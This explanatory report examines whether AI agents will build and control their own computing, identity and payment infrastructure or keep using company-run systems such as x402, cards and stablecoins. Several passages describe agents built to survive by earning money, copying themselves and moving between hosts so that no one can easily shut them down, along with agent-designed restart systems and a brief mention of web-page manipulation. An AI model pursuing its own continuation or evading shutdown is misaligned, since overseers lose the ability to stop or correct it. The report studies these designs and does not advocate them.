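# Whether AI agents would build their own computing and payment infrastructure, and what it would do to markets and oversight

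## What agents run on today, and what it would mean for it to be their own

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools, with some freedom to choose its actions. An agent asked to find a cheaper supplier might search the web, query a paid database, write a short program to compare prices and draft an order. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Economists have long used these terms for brokers and asset managers who act for clients. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) extends them to software, where a program acts but the legal principal is still a person or an institution.

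Agents have begun to pay for market data, the use of other companies' software and computing time, sometimes in amounts below a cent. Companies own nearly all the systems agents use to make these purchases. More capable agents might keep using those systems, or build their own computing platforms, payment systems and ways of dealing with one another. The outcome would affect who earns money from an economy of agents and whether people could still correct or halt that economy.

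### The four layers

Infrastructure means the shared services that other activity depends on. An agent that trades depends on four of them: computing, identity, payment, and a way to find and deal with other agents.

An agent is a running program, so it needs a server and access to a large AI model, which usually runs on somebody else's servers. Cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) rent out servers, and laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic charge for model access by usage. Both normally bill a person or firm that has signed a contract. This billing has started to change in limited ways. BanklessTimes' *Coinbase and AWS Integrate x402 to Let AI Agents Pay With Crypto* (2026) describes how AWS and Coinbase, the American cryptocurrency exchange, connected an agent-payment system to two AWS products, one that delivers web content and one that filters web traffic. The system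 gives agents a new way to pay, but AWS still owns the machines.

The identity layer is the least finished. Passwords, fingerprint readers and codes sent to a phone are meant for a person logging in. According to PPC Land, the industry did not design its present methods for actions that a person has delegated to a program. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that writes login standards, announced a working group on the problem in April 2026. Most agents borrow an identity by using a digital key issued from their principal's account. In regulated finance they have little choice. Gong notes that a software agent cannot become a counterparty on its own, because somebody has to open the account, pass the money-laundering checks and accept liability. Public blockchains don't have these requirements. According to Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the web's delivery and security services,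 a buyer there needs only a crypto wallet, which is software that holds the keys controlling digital money. But a wallet address doesn't identify the person or program that holds the key.

Agents use the same kinds of payment rail as everyone else. A payment rail is a system that moves money from payer to payee, such as a card network, a bank transfer system or a blockchain. Visa and Mastercard run the best-known card networks. On blockchains, agents mostly pay in stablecoins, which are digital tokens with a value fixed to an ordinary currency, usually at one US dollar. Nearly all of these payments settle in USDC, which the American company Circle issues.

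Agents rely on shared protocols to find services and work together. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to outside tools and data, while Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents advertise what they can do and pass tasks to one another. Companies have set up and joined non-profit bodies to look after such protocols. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced 97 new members in a single day in February, including JPMorgan Chase, Huawei and American Express. Agents can also look up services that will sell to them in catalogues such as Coinbase's Bazaar. Sellers don't have to fill in a form, because the Bazaar lists a service after its first successful payment through Coinbase's system. Coinbase advises buyers not to treat a listing as an endorsement, because it is no evidence that the service works.

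A single purchase can depend on all four layers, and on several companies within each. Gong describes a firm that delegates a task to an agent, which relies on a model, a data provider and a wallet operator, each of which relies on further suppliers. Gong argues that assigning responsibility then means establishing both whether the firm authorised the agent and whether every step that cost money stayed within what the firm had asked for.

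### Written, operated, controlled

The phrase "agent-built infrastructure" can describe three quite different situations.

- **Agent-written** infrastructure is built by agents but owned and run by people.
- **Agent-operated** infrastructure is run day to day by agents, while identifiable people can still change or stop it.
- **Agent-controlled** infrastructure is run by agents that hold the keys and funds, so that no principal can change or stop it alone.

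When a company asks a coding agent for a new billing system, the agent may write every line, and perhaps no employee ever reads the code. The system is agent-written, but the company still controls it. The company holds the server account, the bank account and the passwords, and it can switch the system off and buy another. This control may be rather blunt, because a firm that does not understand its own billing code can replace it more easily than amend it. Much new software is already written this way, so it is settled that agents will write infrastructure. It is still an open question who will operate and control what they write.

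A marketplace is harder to classify. Suppose agents admit sellers, set fees and settle disputes around the clock, using servers and payment accounts in a company's name. This marketplace is agent-operated, because the company's directors can still change the rules or close the site. The classification depends on what the directors can do, even if they are unwilling to do it. For example, if ten thousand businesses come to depend on the marketplace, closing it might ruin the company. At some point, a power the directors are afraid to use is no longer much of a safeguard, though it is hard to say where that point is.

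Most products sold as "agent wallets" also belong in the agent-operated class. Buyers who use Coinbase's standard tools sign payments through a wallet that Coinbase manages, and the agent never handles the private key. The principal can limit the size of each payment, the total over a period and whom the agent may pay, much as an employer can limit what an employee spends on a company card.

The last hard case is a program whose keys no person holds. One form is a smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain that executes as written. If its developers publish it without keeping an administrative key, no person controls it afterwards, and no agent does either, because the contract itself makes no choices. The other form is an agent that does make choices and keeps its key to itself, for example by generating the key inside a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot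 read. If no person has a copy of the key or a way to override the agent, the agent fully controls its money.

An agent may control its funds but still rent its computing like any other customer. The owner of the machine then has strong control over the agent, despite not being its principal, because the owner can switch the machine off. A claim that an agent controls its own infrastructure therefore has to specify which layer it means, such as funds or computing.

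Outsiders will often struggle to tell which case they are looking at, and will need evidence about control from outside the blockchain record. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied agent payments on public blockchains in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* and point out that the record doesn't show who controls a payment, and that one operator may control a great many wallets. Hodge (2026) adds in *Who's Actually Paying?* that an ordinary scheduled script leaves the same trace as an agent.

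### Buying one cent's worth of data

The most widely used payment system built for AI agents is x402, an open protocol that lets software pay for a web resource as part of requesting it, usually in stablecoins. Coinbase developed x402 and launched it in May 2025. The name comes from "402 Payment Required", a reply code in HTTP, the protocol that browsers and web servers use to communicate. The code had been in the HTTP standard for decades but was almost never used.

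In the x402 specification's worked example, a query for premium market data costs 10,000 millionths of a USDC, or one cent. x402's documentation page *Facilitator* breaks the payment sequence into twelve steps, which can be reduced to six.

1. **Request.** The agent asks the seller's server for the data, as a browser would ask for a page.
2. **Price.** The server replies with code 402 and a machine-readable bill. The bill gives the amount, the token, the blockchain, the address to pay and a time limit, which is 60 seconds in the example. A seller may offer several ways to pay, and the buyer picks one.
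3. **Signed authorisation.** The agent's wallet signs a short statement that permits a transfer of exactly one cent from its address to the seller's. The statement expires, in the example after 65 seconds, and carries a random number so that nobody can use it twice. The agent sends its request again with the statement attached. No money has moved yet.
4. **Checking.** The seller usually passes the statement to a facilitator, the service that checks an x402 payment and submits it to the blockchain. The facilitator confirms that the signature is genuine, that the buyer has the money, that the amount, the timing and the payee match the bill, and that a simulated transfer succeeds.
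5. **Settlement.** Settlement is the step at which a payment becomes final. The server prepares the data and asks the facilitator to submit the transfer. The facilitator pays the blockchain's own fee and waits for confirmation. The cent goes straight from buyer to seller, and the facilitator never holds it.
6. **Delivery.** The server sends the data with a receipt that identifies the transaction. If settlement failed, it sends another 402 and no data.

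The process is quick and cheap. Coinbase, which runs a large facilitator, aims to settle 95 percent of payments within 0.9 seconds on Base, a blockchain it launched. Coinbase charges a tenth of a cent per payment after the first thousand in a month, which is a tenth of the price in this sale.

The buyer carries more risk than the seller. The seller does the work before the money arrives, so a failed settlement wastes a little computing. But a settled payment is irreversible, so a buyer who receives worthless data has no chargeback and gets the cent back only if the seller returns it. Hodge observes that there is no review between the agent signing a payment and the facilitator broadcasting it, which leaves no place for the confirmation screens and holds that banks rely on. People therefore have to exercise any judgment beforehand, through spending limits.

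Still, a good many parties can stop the sale.

| Party | How it can refuse | Could an agent do without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Sets spending caps or a list of permitted payees | Only if the agent holds its own keys and funds |
| Wallet company | Declines to sign | Yes, by keeping its own keys |
| Seller | Offers no x402 price, or withholds the data | No, though it may find another seller |
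| Facilitator | Rejects the payment at a check or a sanctions screen | Partly; the seller chooses the facilitator |
| Stablecoin issuer | Blocks the buyer's or seller's address | Only with another token that the seller accepts |
| Blockchain operators | Leave the transfer unconfirmed | Only with another network that the seller accepts |

The facilitator may refuse a payment for technical or legal reasons. Coinbase screens both payer and recipient against US sanctions lists and for other signs of risk, once when it checks the payment and again when it settles it. A seller who dislikes this can use another facilitator, or can check and submit payments without one. Anyone can run a facilitator, and the protocol doesn't require the operator to be human. A capable agent could therefore take over this part of the payment layer without asking permission, if sellers were willing to use its service.

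The issuer of the money is much harder to get around. Circle's published access policy allows it to block an address on every blockchain where it issues its stablecoins, which stops the address from sending or receiving them. On 30 May 2026 Circle blocked a smart contract belonging to Zama, a project that offers a confidential version of USDC, freezing about $12.6 million of its users' money, according to BeInCrypto's *Circle Freezes $12.6 Million in Confidential USDC, Exposing Surveillance Risks*. Circle could do the same to an agent with sole possession of its keys. The agent could still sign transfers of its USDC, but they would not go through.

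### Other standards, and who made them

Several other standards serve some of the same purposes. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) gives merchants and payment companies signed proof that a user authorised an agent's purchase. The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), from the payments company Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo, lets agents and online services request, authorise and settle payments with each other. The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) defines how an agent and a shop complete a checkout on a buyer's behalf. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* describes ACP as built by Stripe, OpenAI and Meta. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for registries on the Ethereum blockchain that give an agent an identity and a public record of client feedback, and that also record independent checks on its work.

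MPP, which launched in March 2026, is the closest of these to x402. Visa (2026) extended it to card payments on launch day, so an agent can use it without a stablecoin.

An x402 signature proves that the holder of a key agreed to pay, but not that any person wanted the purchase. AP2 addresses this with "mandates", which are signed digital records that nobody can alter unnoticed. A checkout mandate goes to the merchant and covers what the agent may buy. A payment mandate goes to the payment companies and covers how much the agent may spend and by what means. Each has an open form, which sets limits in advance, and a closed form, which approves one particular purchase. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* gives the example of an agent that buys scarce tickets the moment they go on sale, with no human present, on instructions the user approved earlier. The AP2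 site also includes sample code that combines the two systems, in which an agent pays by x402 under an AP2 mandate. Even if no person approved such a payment at the time, it can still be traced to a person who set its terms.

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes a censorship-resistant identifier that an agent can carry from one platform to another. It would be stored in a registry on a public blockchain rather than in a company's customer database. If agents ever hold identities that no firm can revoke, they could plausibly get them through a registry like this. But Hodge reports that most participants in agent payments do not currently use such registries, and that nobody verifies the ownership claims in them. Singh (2026) traces the proposal itself to people at established organizations: the wallet maker MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase.

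x402 changed ownership in 2026. On 14 July the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts much of the world's shared open-source software, announced that a new x402 Foundation was operating and that Coinbase had finished contributing the protocol. The x402 Foundation had 40 members. The 17 premier members were Adyen, AWS, American Express, Circle, Cloudflare, Coinbase, Fiserv, Google, Mastercard, the Monad Foundation, MoonPay, Ripple, Shopify, the Solana Foundation, the Stellar Development Foundation, Stripe and Visa. The 18 general members included KakaoPay, Fireblocks, Polygon Labs and World Liberty Financial, and the five associate members included the Cardano Foundation. Block joined in September, according to PYMNTS's *Block Joins Push to Standardize Agentic Payments* (2026).

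The list includes long-standing rivals, with Visa and Mastercard alongside companies whose products bypass card networks. Stripe belongs to the body behind x402 but also promotes MPP. Large payment firms probably do not know which standard will win and want influence over each. Membership is weak evidence of interest, and the payments themselves remain small. Coinbase gave up ownership of x402 but kept the services around it, including its facilitator and the Bazaar.

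People and companies built every one of these systems. Their engineers may well have used coding agents to write some of the software, but people chose the rules and companies own the services. The x402 Foundation's arrangements keep people and companies in control. Linux Foundation's *The x402 Foundation* describes technical work as open to all contributors, while the foundation keeps control of business governance and funding. Premier members appoint representatives to the governing board, which decides the budget. When PayPal took a seat in November 2026, it named Jay Mok, its director for agentic payments and trust, as its representative (EconoTimes, *PayPal Gains a Governing Board Seat at x402 Foundation*, 2026).

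## The case that agents will build and own what they run on

Some developers and researchers expect this company-owned arrangement to be temporary. The best-known statement of their view is a February 2026 essay by the AI developer Sigil Wen, who argued for a "Web 4.0" whose users would be AI agents. The essay drew five million views, according to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026). In August, Reilly proposed a technical definition of the term in *Web4* (2026), saying that industry and the press had been using it without one.

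Wen's writing and the academic work closest to it make an argument with five premises:

1. Existing systems for computing, identity and payment assume a human user with a legal identity and an account.
2. That requirement, more than any lack of intelligence, now limits what agents can do.
3. The parts needed to do without it already exist.
4. Somebody will profit by combining them.
5. Agents that pay for themselves will outlast agents that do not.

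If this is right, a growing share of agents will run on systems that no person has to open, approve or pay for. Many agents could fail without changing this outcome. Wen expects agents' returns to look like those of start-ups, where most attempts fail and a few grow very large, and the successful agents would then pay for copies of themselves. He predicts that the machine economy will overtake the human one. In a passage that Future Humanism quotes, he bases this on agents' numbers and speed rather than on superior intelligence, since they would run without sleep and make payments far faster than people do.

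### A web that expects a person

Wen points out that a model that can write and deploy software cannot rent even a five-dollar server to run it on. A person has to open the account, log in and approve the payment. ChainCatcher reports that Wen sees the obstacle as permission, because people built the internet on the assumption that its users would be human.

Xu (2026) argues in *The Agent Economy* that software lacks the documents that banks and card networks ask for, and that even a shell company set up for an agent still depends on human directors or beneficiaries. Xu proposes that agents use blockchains instead, where they need only a wallet. Smart contracts could also replace courts in simple deals by holding a payment until the seller submits proof that the work is done.

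Xu also objects to the cost of card payments. Stripe's standard American price for an online card payment is 2.9 percent plus 30 cents, so the fixed charge alone would be thirty times the price of a one-cent data query. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted 11.64 million x402 payments on the Base blockchain over 30 days, worth $639,049 in all, or about five and a half cents each. The fixed charges alone on that many card payments would have come to roughly $3.5 million. A seller could avoid this by charging a card once for a month's purchases, but then the buyer would need an account and somebody who can be relied on to pay the bill.

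The barriers are real, but it is less clear whether they are the main limit on agents. In the one fairly direct test so far, *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks from late March. The agents had no assigned task and were meant to keep themselves going. They ran into phone verification, CAPTCHAs and unreliable logins, and the researchers had to create accounts for them. These difficulties support Wen's view.

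Even with those accounts, the agents earned almost nothing. The researchers say this was because the open internet offers agents very few ways to earn, and because the agents were much better at solving problems they were given than at finding ones worth solving. So permission was not the only limit in spring 2026. The six agents ran on models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The stronger models available now may well be better at finding work, but they would face the same sign-up forms.

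The barrier also matters less than Wen suggests for most agents in commercial use. An agent that works for a company can use the company's accounts, and the company may prefer that. The requirement for a human is most restrictive for an agent with no principal, and few people have had a reason to create one.

### Conway and the Automaton

Wen's project has two parts. Conway is a set of services that a developer can attach to an existing agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, to give it a wallet and an identity. Its hosting service, Conway Cloud, rents out servers, resells access to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others, and registers domain names. Customers pay in stablecoins and need no account or identity check. The Automaton is an open-source agent designed to run on these services.

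Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* points out that none of the components was new. Agent wallets and x402 already existed, and so did the "heartbeat", a timer that wakes an agent at intervals to look for work. Wen combined them around a single rule. The project's documentation, Conway Research's *Automaton*, states it as "If it cannot pay, it stops existing."

When a person first starts an Automaton, the program generates an Ethereum wallet and prompts the person for a name and a founding instruction. It then repeatedly decides what to do, acts and checks the results, with its balance always in view. While it has plenty of money, it uses a leading model. As the balance falls, it switches to a cheaper model and drops less urgent tasks, then cuts its use of models to a minimum while it looks for any source of income. It stops when the balance reaches zero. A successful Automaton can start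 a second agent, fund the new agent's wallet and write its founding instruction.

Conway Research also limited what its agents may do by giving every Automaton a three-part "constitution", which it cannot edit and must pass on to any agents it creates. The first law forbids harming people and takes priority over the agent's own survival. The second allows the agent to support itself only through honest work that others choose to pay for. The third forbids deception and gives the creator full rights to audit the agent. Software protects the files, but the laws are instructions to a language model, so they limit the agent only as far as the model follows them. Wen says the project's openness is a safety measure, since outsiders can watch how the agents develop. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, objected that such agents loosen the tie between people and AI.

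Conway is good evidence that the parts exist but weaker evidence that they work well. Bankless could not verify that Conway Cloud delivers at any meaningful scale. The payment layer is the most developed, judging by the number of x402 transactions. Identity is less developed, because an agent can easily register but can't yet build much of a reputation. The Automaton registers under ERC-8004, the proposed standard for agent registries, which had 386,665 registered identities on 26 blockchains when Jin and colleagues collected their data in August 2026. BNB Smart Chain, the network with the most identities, had only about one client review for every twenty identities. The registry meant to hold independent checks on agents' work had no confirmed deployment on a main network when *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined the system.

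### Xu's five layers

Conway covers servers, models, wallets and domain names. Xu proposes going further and replacing human intermediaries at every level, from electricity to government.

The bottom layer is hardware and energy. Owners of processors would list their machines and prices on a blockchain, and agents would bid for time from their own wallets, with smart contracts allocating machines and releasing payment. Agents would buy electricity in much the same way, through smart meters. The next layer is identity. An agent would issue its own identifier and build up "reputation capital", a record of past performance that it could pledge in place of collateral. An agent with nothing to seize could still borrow, because a default would damage the record that brings it work. Xu wants the record split by type of task, so that good work reviewing code does not count towards an agent's reputation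 for writing novels.

The third layer holds the model and its tools, connected through the Model Context Protocol. The fourth handles money through programmable wallets that can follow budgeting rules, such as keeping a minimum reserve or setting aside a fixed share of income for computing. At the top are "agentic DAOs". A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a body whose voting rules and treasury run as smart contracts. In Xu's version, AI agents would be some or all of the voters and would decide on prices, shared spending and changes to the underlying protocols.

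This is a design, not a working system, and Xu acknowledges three gaps. A blockchain cannot verify that an agent repaired a pump or delivered a parcel, so there is no reliable way to trigger automatic payment. Blockchains also take seconds or minutes to agree on a transaction, while some agents decide in milliseconds. Finally, buyers have no efficient way to confirm which model produced an answer.

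Agents using the hardware market would still not own the machines they run on. Their dependence would be spread over many owners, any of whom could still shut off a machine. That may be enough independence for an agent that can move quickly.

Xu still wants to keep agents within human reach, and calls for emergency kill-switches and human jurisdiction over critical infrastructure. Xu also recommends that an agent's human sponsor be liable for it at first, with insurance and the agent's own deposits gradually taking over. Xu concedes that liable sponsors will keep tight control of their agents. If so, the early years of the Agent Economy would look much like the present.

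### The self-sovereign agent

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analyses where this path could lead, without advocating it. Its stated aim is to get governments and developers thinking about such systems before they arrive.

A self-sovereign agent is defined as a persistent AI system that sustains its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans, decides and acts through digital interfaces without ongoing human participation. It has four properties: it works without real-time human oversight, it obtains and spends enough to keep running without a fixed sponsor, it can move or restart elsewhere so that no single actor can easily shut it down, and it can change its behaviour and tools when conditions change.

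Qu and colleagues treat self-sovereignty as a matter of degree and set out four levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | What it takes to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carries out long tasks, using a sponsor's accounts and money | The sponsor ends the program or revokes its credentials |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Controls its own funds and expects to earn at least its running costs | The host shuts down the machine or account, whatever the agent's balance |
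| 3. Replication-persistent | Starts copies on new machines and hands over its keys and memory | Hosts remove copies faster than new ones appear |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also tests and adopts changes to its own strategies, tools and code | The same race, against an agent that adapts to each countermeasure |

An agent at the second level controls its money but not its computing. It begins to meet the test for agent-controlled infrastructure only at the third level, where it would still rent its servers. Its security would come from being able to leave any one of them.

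The levels are less sequential in practice than in the table. The Automaton has features from the top two levels, since it can copy itself and edit its own code, but it is unclear whether any Automaton has reached the second level, where it covers its costs.

Qu and colleagues also claim less than Wen, who predicts that agents will outnumber humans. They argue that self-sovereign agents could soon exist and that a small number would matter, as early botnets did. They accept that cloud companies and governments can make these agents rare, but doubt that anyone can prevent them entirely, because an agent can spread across providers and countries. Evidence that most agents fail to support themselves therefore counts heavily against Wen's forecast but only slightly against their claim.

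### What agents have earned so far

Wen has said little about what the agents earn. He told TBPN in February that thousands of Automatons were checking the project's code repository for updates. He also said that server credits he loaded at $1,000 a time were gone within minutes, and that he had used up the limits on his personal credit cards. This suggests plenty of demand, but Wen was paying for it. Asked what the agents earned from, he mentioned prediction markets and software services but gave no details, saying that a successful agent would keep its method quiet, as a human trader would. That may be true, but his account can't be checked without those details. Blockworks' *Thursday links* put the balance of Wen's own agent at 42.17 USDC, which doesn't show how much it had earned.

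*Surviving as an AI Agent*, published under the name Tiphis, presents itself as the work of an agent called Fortune Cat that had run on Conway Cloud for more than 230 hours. The post reports $7.61 in remaining credit and 371 child agents, all defunct. It lists four ways of making money that "actually work" but doesn't say how much any of them earned, and it ends by asking readers for tips. Nobody has confirmed that an agent wrote it. If the figures are accurate, the agent could copy itself hundreds of times but had not found a business.

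Qu and colleagues cite a developer who reported that his agent made about $200 in a week from more than 2,000 blog posts. They give no figure for the agent's running costs. They also note that most earlier agents with their own wallets depended on a single source of income, usually the launch of a novelty cryptocurrency.

The *OpenLife* experiment is better evidence, because the researchers had no hosting service to sell and reported their agents' failure. Each of the six agents started with $600 and was meant to run until the money ran out. None earned enough to continue, so from 9 May the researchers kept them going with an allowance of $15 a day. In mid-June, on day 85, a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays one agent had written. This was the first money any of the agents had earned without being given a task.

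If agents found steady income, those that funded themselves might take over. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) tested something close to this in a simulation of file-sharing servers that follow fixed rules and use no language model. The servers paid their own rent and could pay for new servers out of any surplus. Starting with €10,000 and no income, the fleet grew to 33 servers and ran out of money on day 153. With income added, it kept between 40 and 80 servers running for 510 days, although 190 individual servers expired during that time.

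The simulation supports the logic of Wen's premise, because it shows that a population can last on income even while its members keep failing. But the researchers supplied the income, and whether real agents can earn it is still disputed. The simulation also casts some doubt on which agents would succeed. The researchers had expected cautious servers, which kept larger reserves, to survive better when income paused, but they did not, and the quick spenders spread. This kind of competition favors the agents that multiply, and they may not be the ones doing the honest and useful work that the Automaton's constitution requires.

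### Who does the building, and who keeps the keys

Even if all five premises are true, they imply only that someone will build infrastructure for agents, not that agents will. So far, people have built it. Wen wrote the essay, released the code and bought the physical servers for Conway Cloud. Blockworks quotes him as saying that the big opportunity of the next decade lies in "building the infrastructure that lets AI agents generate revenue", which is advice aimed at human founders. Conway shows that there is demand for infrastructure made for agents, but it isn't an example of agents building it.

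*OpenLife* comes closer. Its agents devised two systems for their own use. In one, established agents vouch for a newcomer by signing a record of its memory. The other confirms that a member's machine has failed before an encrypted copy may restart elsewhere. However, the researchers had earlier deleted a default instruction not to pursue self-preservation and told the agents that they were artificial life. The researchers could also halt any agent at any time. The episode shows that agents can design such systems when people have given them a reason to.

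The argument understates how much depends on an agent having a reason to keep running. Xu writes that machines have no inherent drive to survive and that somebody must specify their goals. In the Automaton, Wen specified survival. Qu and colleagues likewise assume a developer who sets a lasting goal, such as long-term survival or steady revenue. A defender of the strong view could reply that nobody needs to specify survival, because an agent with any long task has some reason to avoid depending on an account that a company might suspend. This is plausible, but none of these projects tested it, since they all used agents built to persist.

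The premises also support different conclusions. If systems built for humans slow agents down, agents need systems they can use without a person at each step. Infrastructure that agents operate would be enough, even if the principal sets a spending cap and keeps the power to intervene. Removing obstacles such as sign-up forms doesn't require giving the agent sole control. The premise that the parts exist supports agent ownership a little more, because a wallet can put money under an agent's sole control, though the issuer can still freeze it. No comparable part exists for computing. An Automaton rents its machine from Conway and uses models that belong to the large laboratories, and either could cut it off.

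The survival premise is the one that supports agent control, since an agent that nobody can switch off should, other things equal, last longer than one that somebody can. But an agent with a rich sponsor can also last a long time. A bank's fraud-checking agent doesn't need to earn money, and it will run for as long as the bank finds it useful. Self-funding is therefore an advantage mainly over agents without a sponsor.

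Developers seeking profit might either give up control of their agents or keep it. Qu and colleagues argue that giving up control could be profitable, because an agent that depends on no single platform is harder to suspend and so a more reliable source of income. They add that some people will release independent agents as an experiment rather than for profit. But of the ways a developer and an agent's copies could share money, they expect early systems to use arrangements that pay the developer. In one, each copy keeps its own wallet and sends part of any surplus to the developer. In the other, all the copies share a wallet, and the developer can stop them from growing by emptying it.

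## The case that agents will use what companies build

Wen and Xu have in mind an agent with no person or company behind it. Most agents in commercial use work for a company that already has a bank account, a credit record and regular suppliers. People who expect agents to remain customers of existing firms base their case on these agents. They see an agent as a new way for a company to place orders, and expect the company's suppliers to adjust to taking orders from software. They accept that agents need some new products, but doubt that anyone would gain much by replacing firms that already compete to serve agents.

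Payments are a good place to test this view, because old and new systems compete there directly and many of their prices are public.

### What a card payment includes

Some investors expect agents to abandon cards. Sellers pay a fee on every card payment, and part of it, called interchange, goes to the buyer's bank. People rarely think about this fee, but an agent told to cut costs might use stablecoins to avoid it. When Citrini Research published a version of this argument, shares in card companies fell sharply. Noah Levine replied in a16z crypto's *Agentic commerce won’t kill cards, but it’ll open a gap* that he wanted Citrini to be right, but that it overlooks what cards do besides moving money.

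A card gives its holder unsecured credit, so the bank pays the seller now and the holder repays the bank later. It also allows pre-authorisation, in which a seller reserves money before the final price is known, as a hotel does at check-in. The card networks screen payments for fraud using patterns from billions of earlier payments. A buyer can also dispute a charge, and the bank may then take the money back from the seller in a "chargeback". In Levine's example, an agent books a hotel room that is nothing like its listing. A customer who paid by card can dispute the charge, but one who paid in stablecoins has lost the money.

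Stablecoin systems have begun to copy parts of this. x402 has an "upto" scheme, in which the buyer authorises a maximum and then pays for what it used, much like a pre-authorisation. Sellers had barely used it by June 2026, when Ling and colleagues found 259 services advertising the scheme and traced 185 of them to a single address that had never settled a payment. Credit and dispute rights are harder to copy because somebody, probably a company, has to bear the loss or judge the complaint.

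These extras are worth less on the purchases that only agents make. Nobody will dispute a one-cent data query, and a seller can't take back computing time that the buyer has already used. Levine's argument is therefore strongest for things people already buy. In research it commissioned with the data firm Artemis, Visa similarly expects cards to suit purchases on a person's behalf, such as flights, and stablecoins to suit payments of less than a dollar between programs. Visa also concedes that dispute rules assume one clear order placed at human speed. Nobody has settled whether the user, the agent's platform, the model's developer or the merchant is responsible when an agent buys the wrong thing.

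Levine also rejects the idea that agents cannot hold cards. A phone can't pass an identity check either, yet people pay with phones. The phone carries a "token", a substitute number that points to the owner's card, and an agent can carry one too. Visa has issued more than 16 billion of these tokens. This is a good answer to Wen for any agent with a principal, since the principal has already passed the bank's checks, but it doesn't help an agent without one.

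### Sellers that card companies turn away

Levine does see a role for stablecoins, but he thinks the people who need them are sellers. He imagines someone using AI tools to build a financial data service in four hours. The service has no website, terms of use or registered business. It charges a tenth of a cent per call, and one customer's agent makes 40,000 calls in a week, which brings in $40.

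A card processor would probably reject this seller. Processors are liable when a seller commits fraud or runs up chargebacks, so they turn away applicants whose risk they can't judge. The agent's principal may have a good card, but the seller would have no way to accept it, which is a different obstacle from the one Wen describes. With x402, the seller can take stablecoins without a processor's approval.

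Levine expects this gap to close eventually, because card processors have absorbed every earlier wave of small online sellers. But they have done so slowly. PayPal pioneered a model in which one company takes payments for many small sellers and bears their risk. The first industry guidelines for underwriting that model came 16 years after PayPal launched.

Levine writes for a16z crypto, Andreessen Horowitz's crypto venture arm, which invests in companies that would profit from wider use of stablecoins. His forecast that cards will win most agent commerce goes against the firm's interest, so it deserves more weight. His forecast of a gap for stablecoins to fill suits the firm better, though his reasoning about processors and risk seems sound.

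### Buying on account

In *Tourists in the bazaar*, written for the same investor, a16z crypto, Sam Broner doubts that agents will do most of their buying one payment at a time. He expects successful agents to behave like a local restaurant owner, who buys on credit from the same butcher and fishmonger every time, rather than like a tourist in a bazaar, who haggles at each stall and pays on the spot.

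Broner expects a few large agent platforms in each line of business, with most smaller agents built on top of them, because good terms with suppliers are harder to copy than software. A travel agent that books a million flights a year gets better prices from airlines than one that books ten, and the same should be true of a program that books flights.

Users would pay these platforms by subscription or by task. The platforms would pay their suppliers on negotiated terms, with volume discounts, credit lines and invoices due after 30 days. The choice of payment rail would then matter little, because even an ordinary bank transfer's fee would be spread over a month of purchases. Companies already buy much of their computing and model access on account, so this part of Broner's forecast requires little change.

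Broner still expects stablecoin use to grow. He argues that cards are reasonably priced for payments between $20 and $1,000, but agents often pay less or more than that. Card software is also designed for a person to approve the purchase, and the industry took more than 15 years to make saved cards work well online. He thinks developers who can't wait for cards to adapt will start with stablecoins and keep using them as new suppliers become regular ones.

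This is plausible for new suppliers, but the same inertia favors established ones. A company that sends an agent to buy from its current cloud provider has no reason to change how it pays. Broner's forecast also depends on card companies adapting slowly, and in 2026 they moved faster than his account suggests.

### What the established companies now offer

Mastercard launched Agent Pay for Machines on 10 June for automated payments as small as fractions of a cent (Mastercard, 2026). Each agent gets a credential, and the organisation deploying it sets spending limits that software enforces. Mastercard says it guarantees settlement whether the money moves by card, bank account or stablecoin. The service's first partners and supporters included Coinbase, Stripe and Cloudflare.

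On the same day, Visa (2026) announced a directory of agents and merchants it has verified, along with a partnership to put Visa payments into OpenAI's products. It also showed an early prototype that lets agents pay by card from the command line, the text interface where developers and coding agents often work. Three weeks later, Visa (2026) reported that agents were making live purchases from independent European merchants, within limits set by cardholders. Visa also sells merchants a service, Intelligent Commerce Connect, that accepts payments from several agent protocols, including MPP.

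Stripe similarly lets sellers charge agents through either MPP or x402. According to Stripe's *Machine payments*, the money arrives in the seller's usual Stripe balance in ordinary currency, and the seller can issue refunds. For card payments, the agent uses a "shared payment token", which permits limited use of a customer's card and then expires.

Amazon built its version into the platform where developers run their agents and made it generally available on 18 August (AWS, *AgentCore payments is now generally available in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, 2026). A developer connects a wallet from Coinbase or Stripe and opens a payment session with a time limit and, optionally, a budget. AWS's sample code allows $100 over 60 minutes. When the agent is billed through x402, Amazon's software signs and sends the payment while the agent continues its task. The service denies further payments once the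 budget is spent or the session expires (AWS, *Create a payment session*).

Amazon enforces this limit outside the language model. A malicious web page might trick the agent into buying something useless, but it couldn't make the agent spend more than the limit.

Amazon's service uses stablecoins, but the agent is still a customer of Amazon, a wallet company and a stablecoin issuer. So stablecoins could take a large share of agent payments from cards without any agent owning part of the system. The competition between cards and stablecoins is mostly between companies, several of which sell both.

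Product launches show that these companies want the business, but not that they have much of it yet. On Mastercard's earnings call for the third quarter of 2026, chief executive Michael Miebach said agent commerce was in its "early days", with volumes growing weekly but not yet significant, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* (2026). Visa was still recruiting for its trials in mid-November. Business News This Week's *Visa Advances Global Agentic Commerce* reports that more than 140 participants had joined a programme that tests whether merchants and payment companies can handle purchases by agents.

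### A thousand calls at one cent

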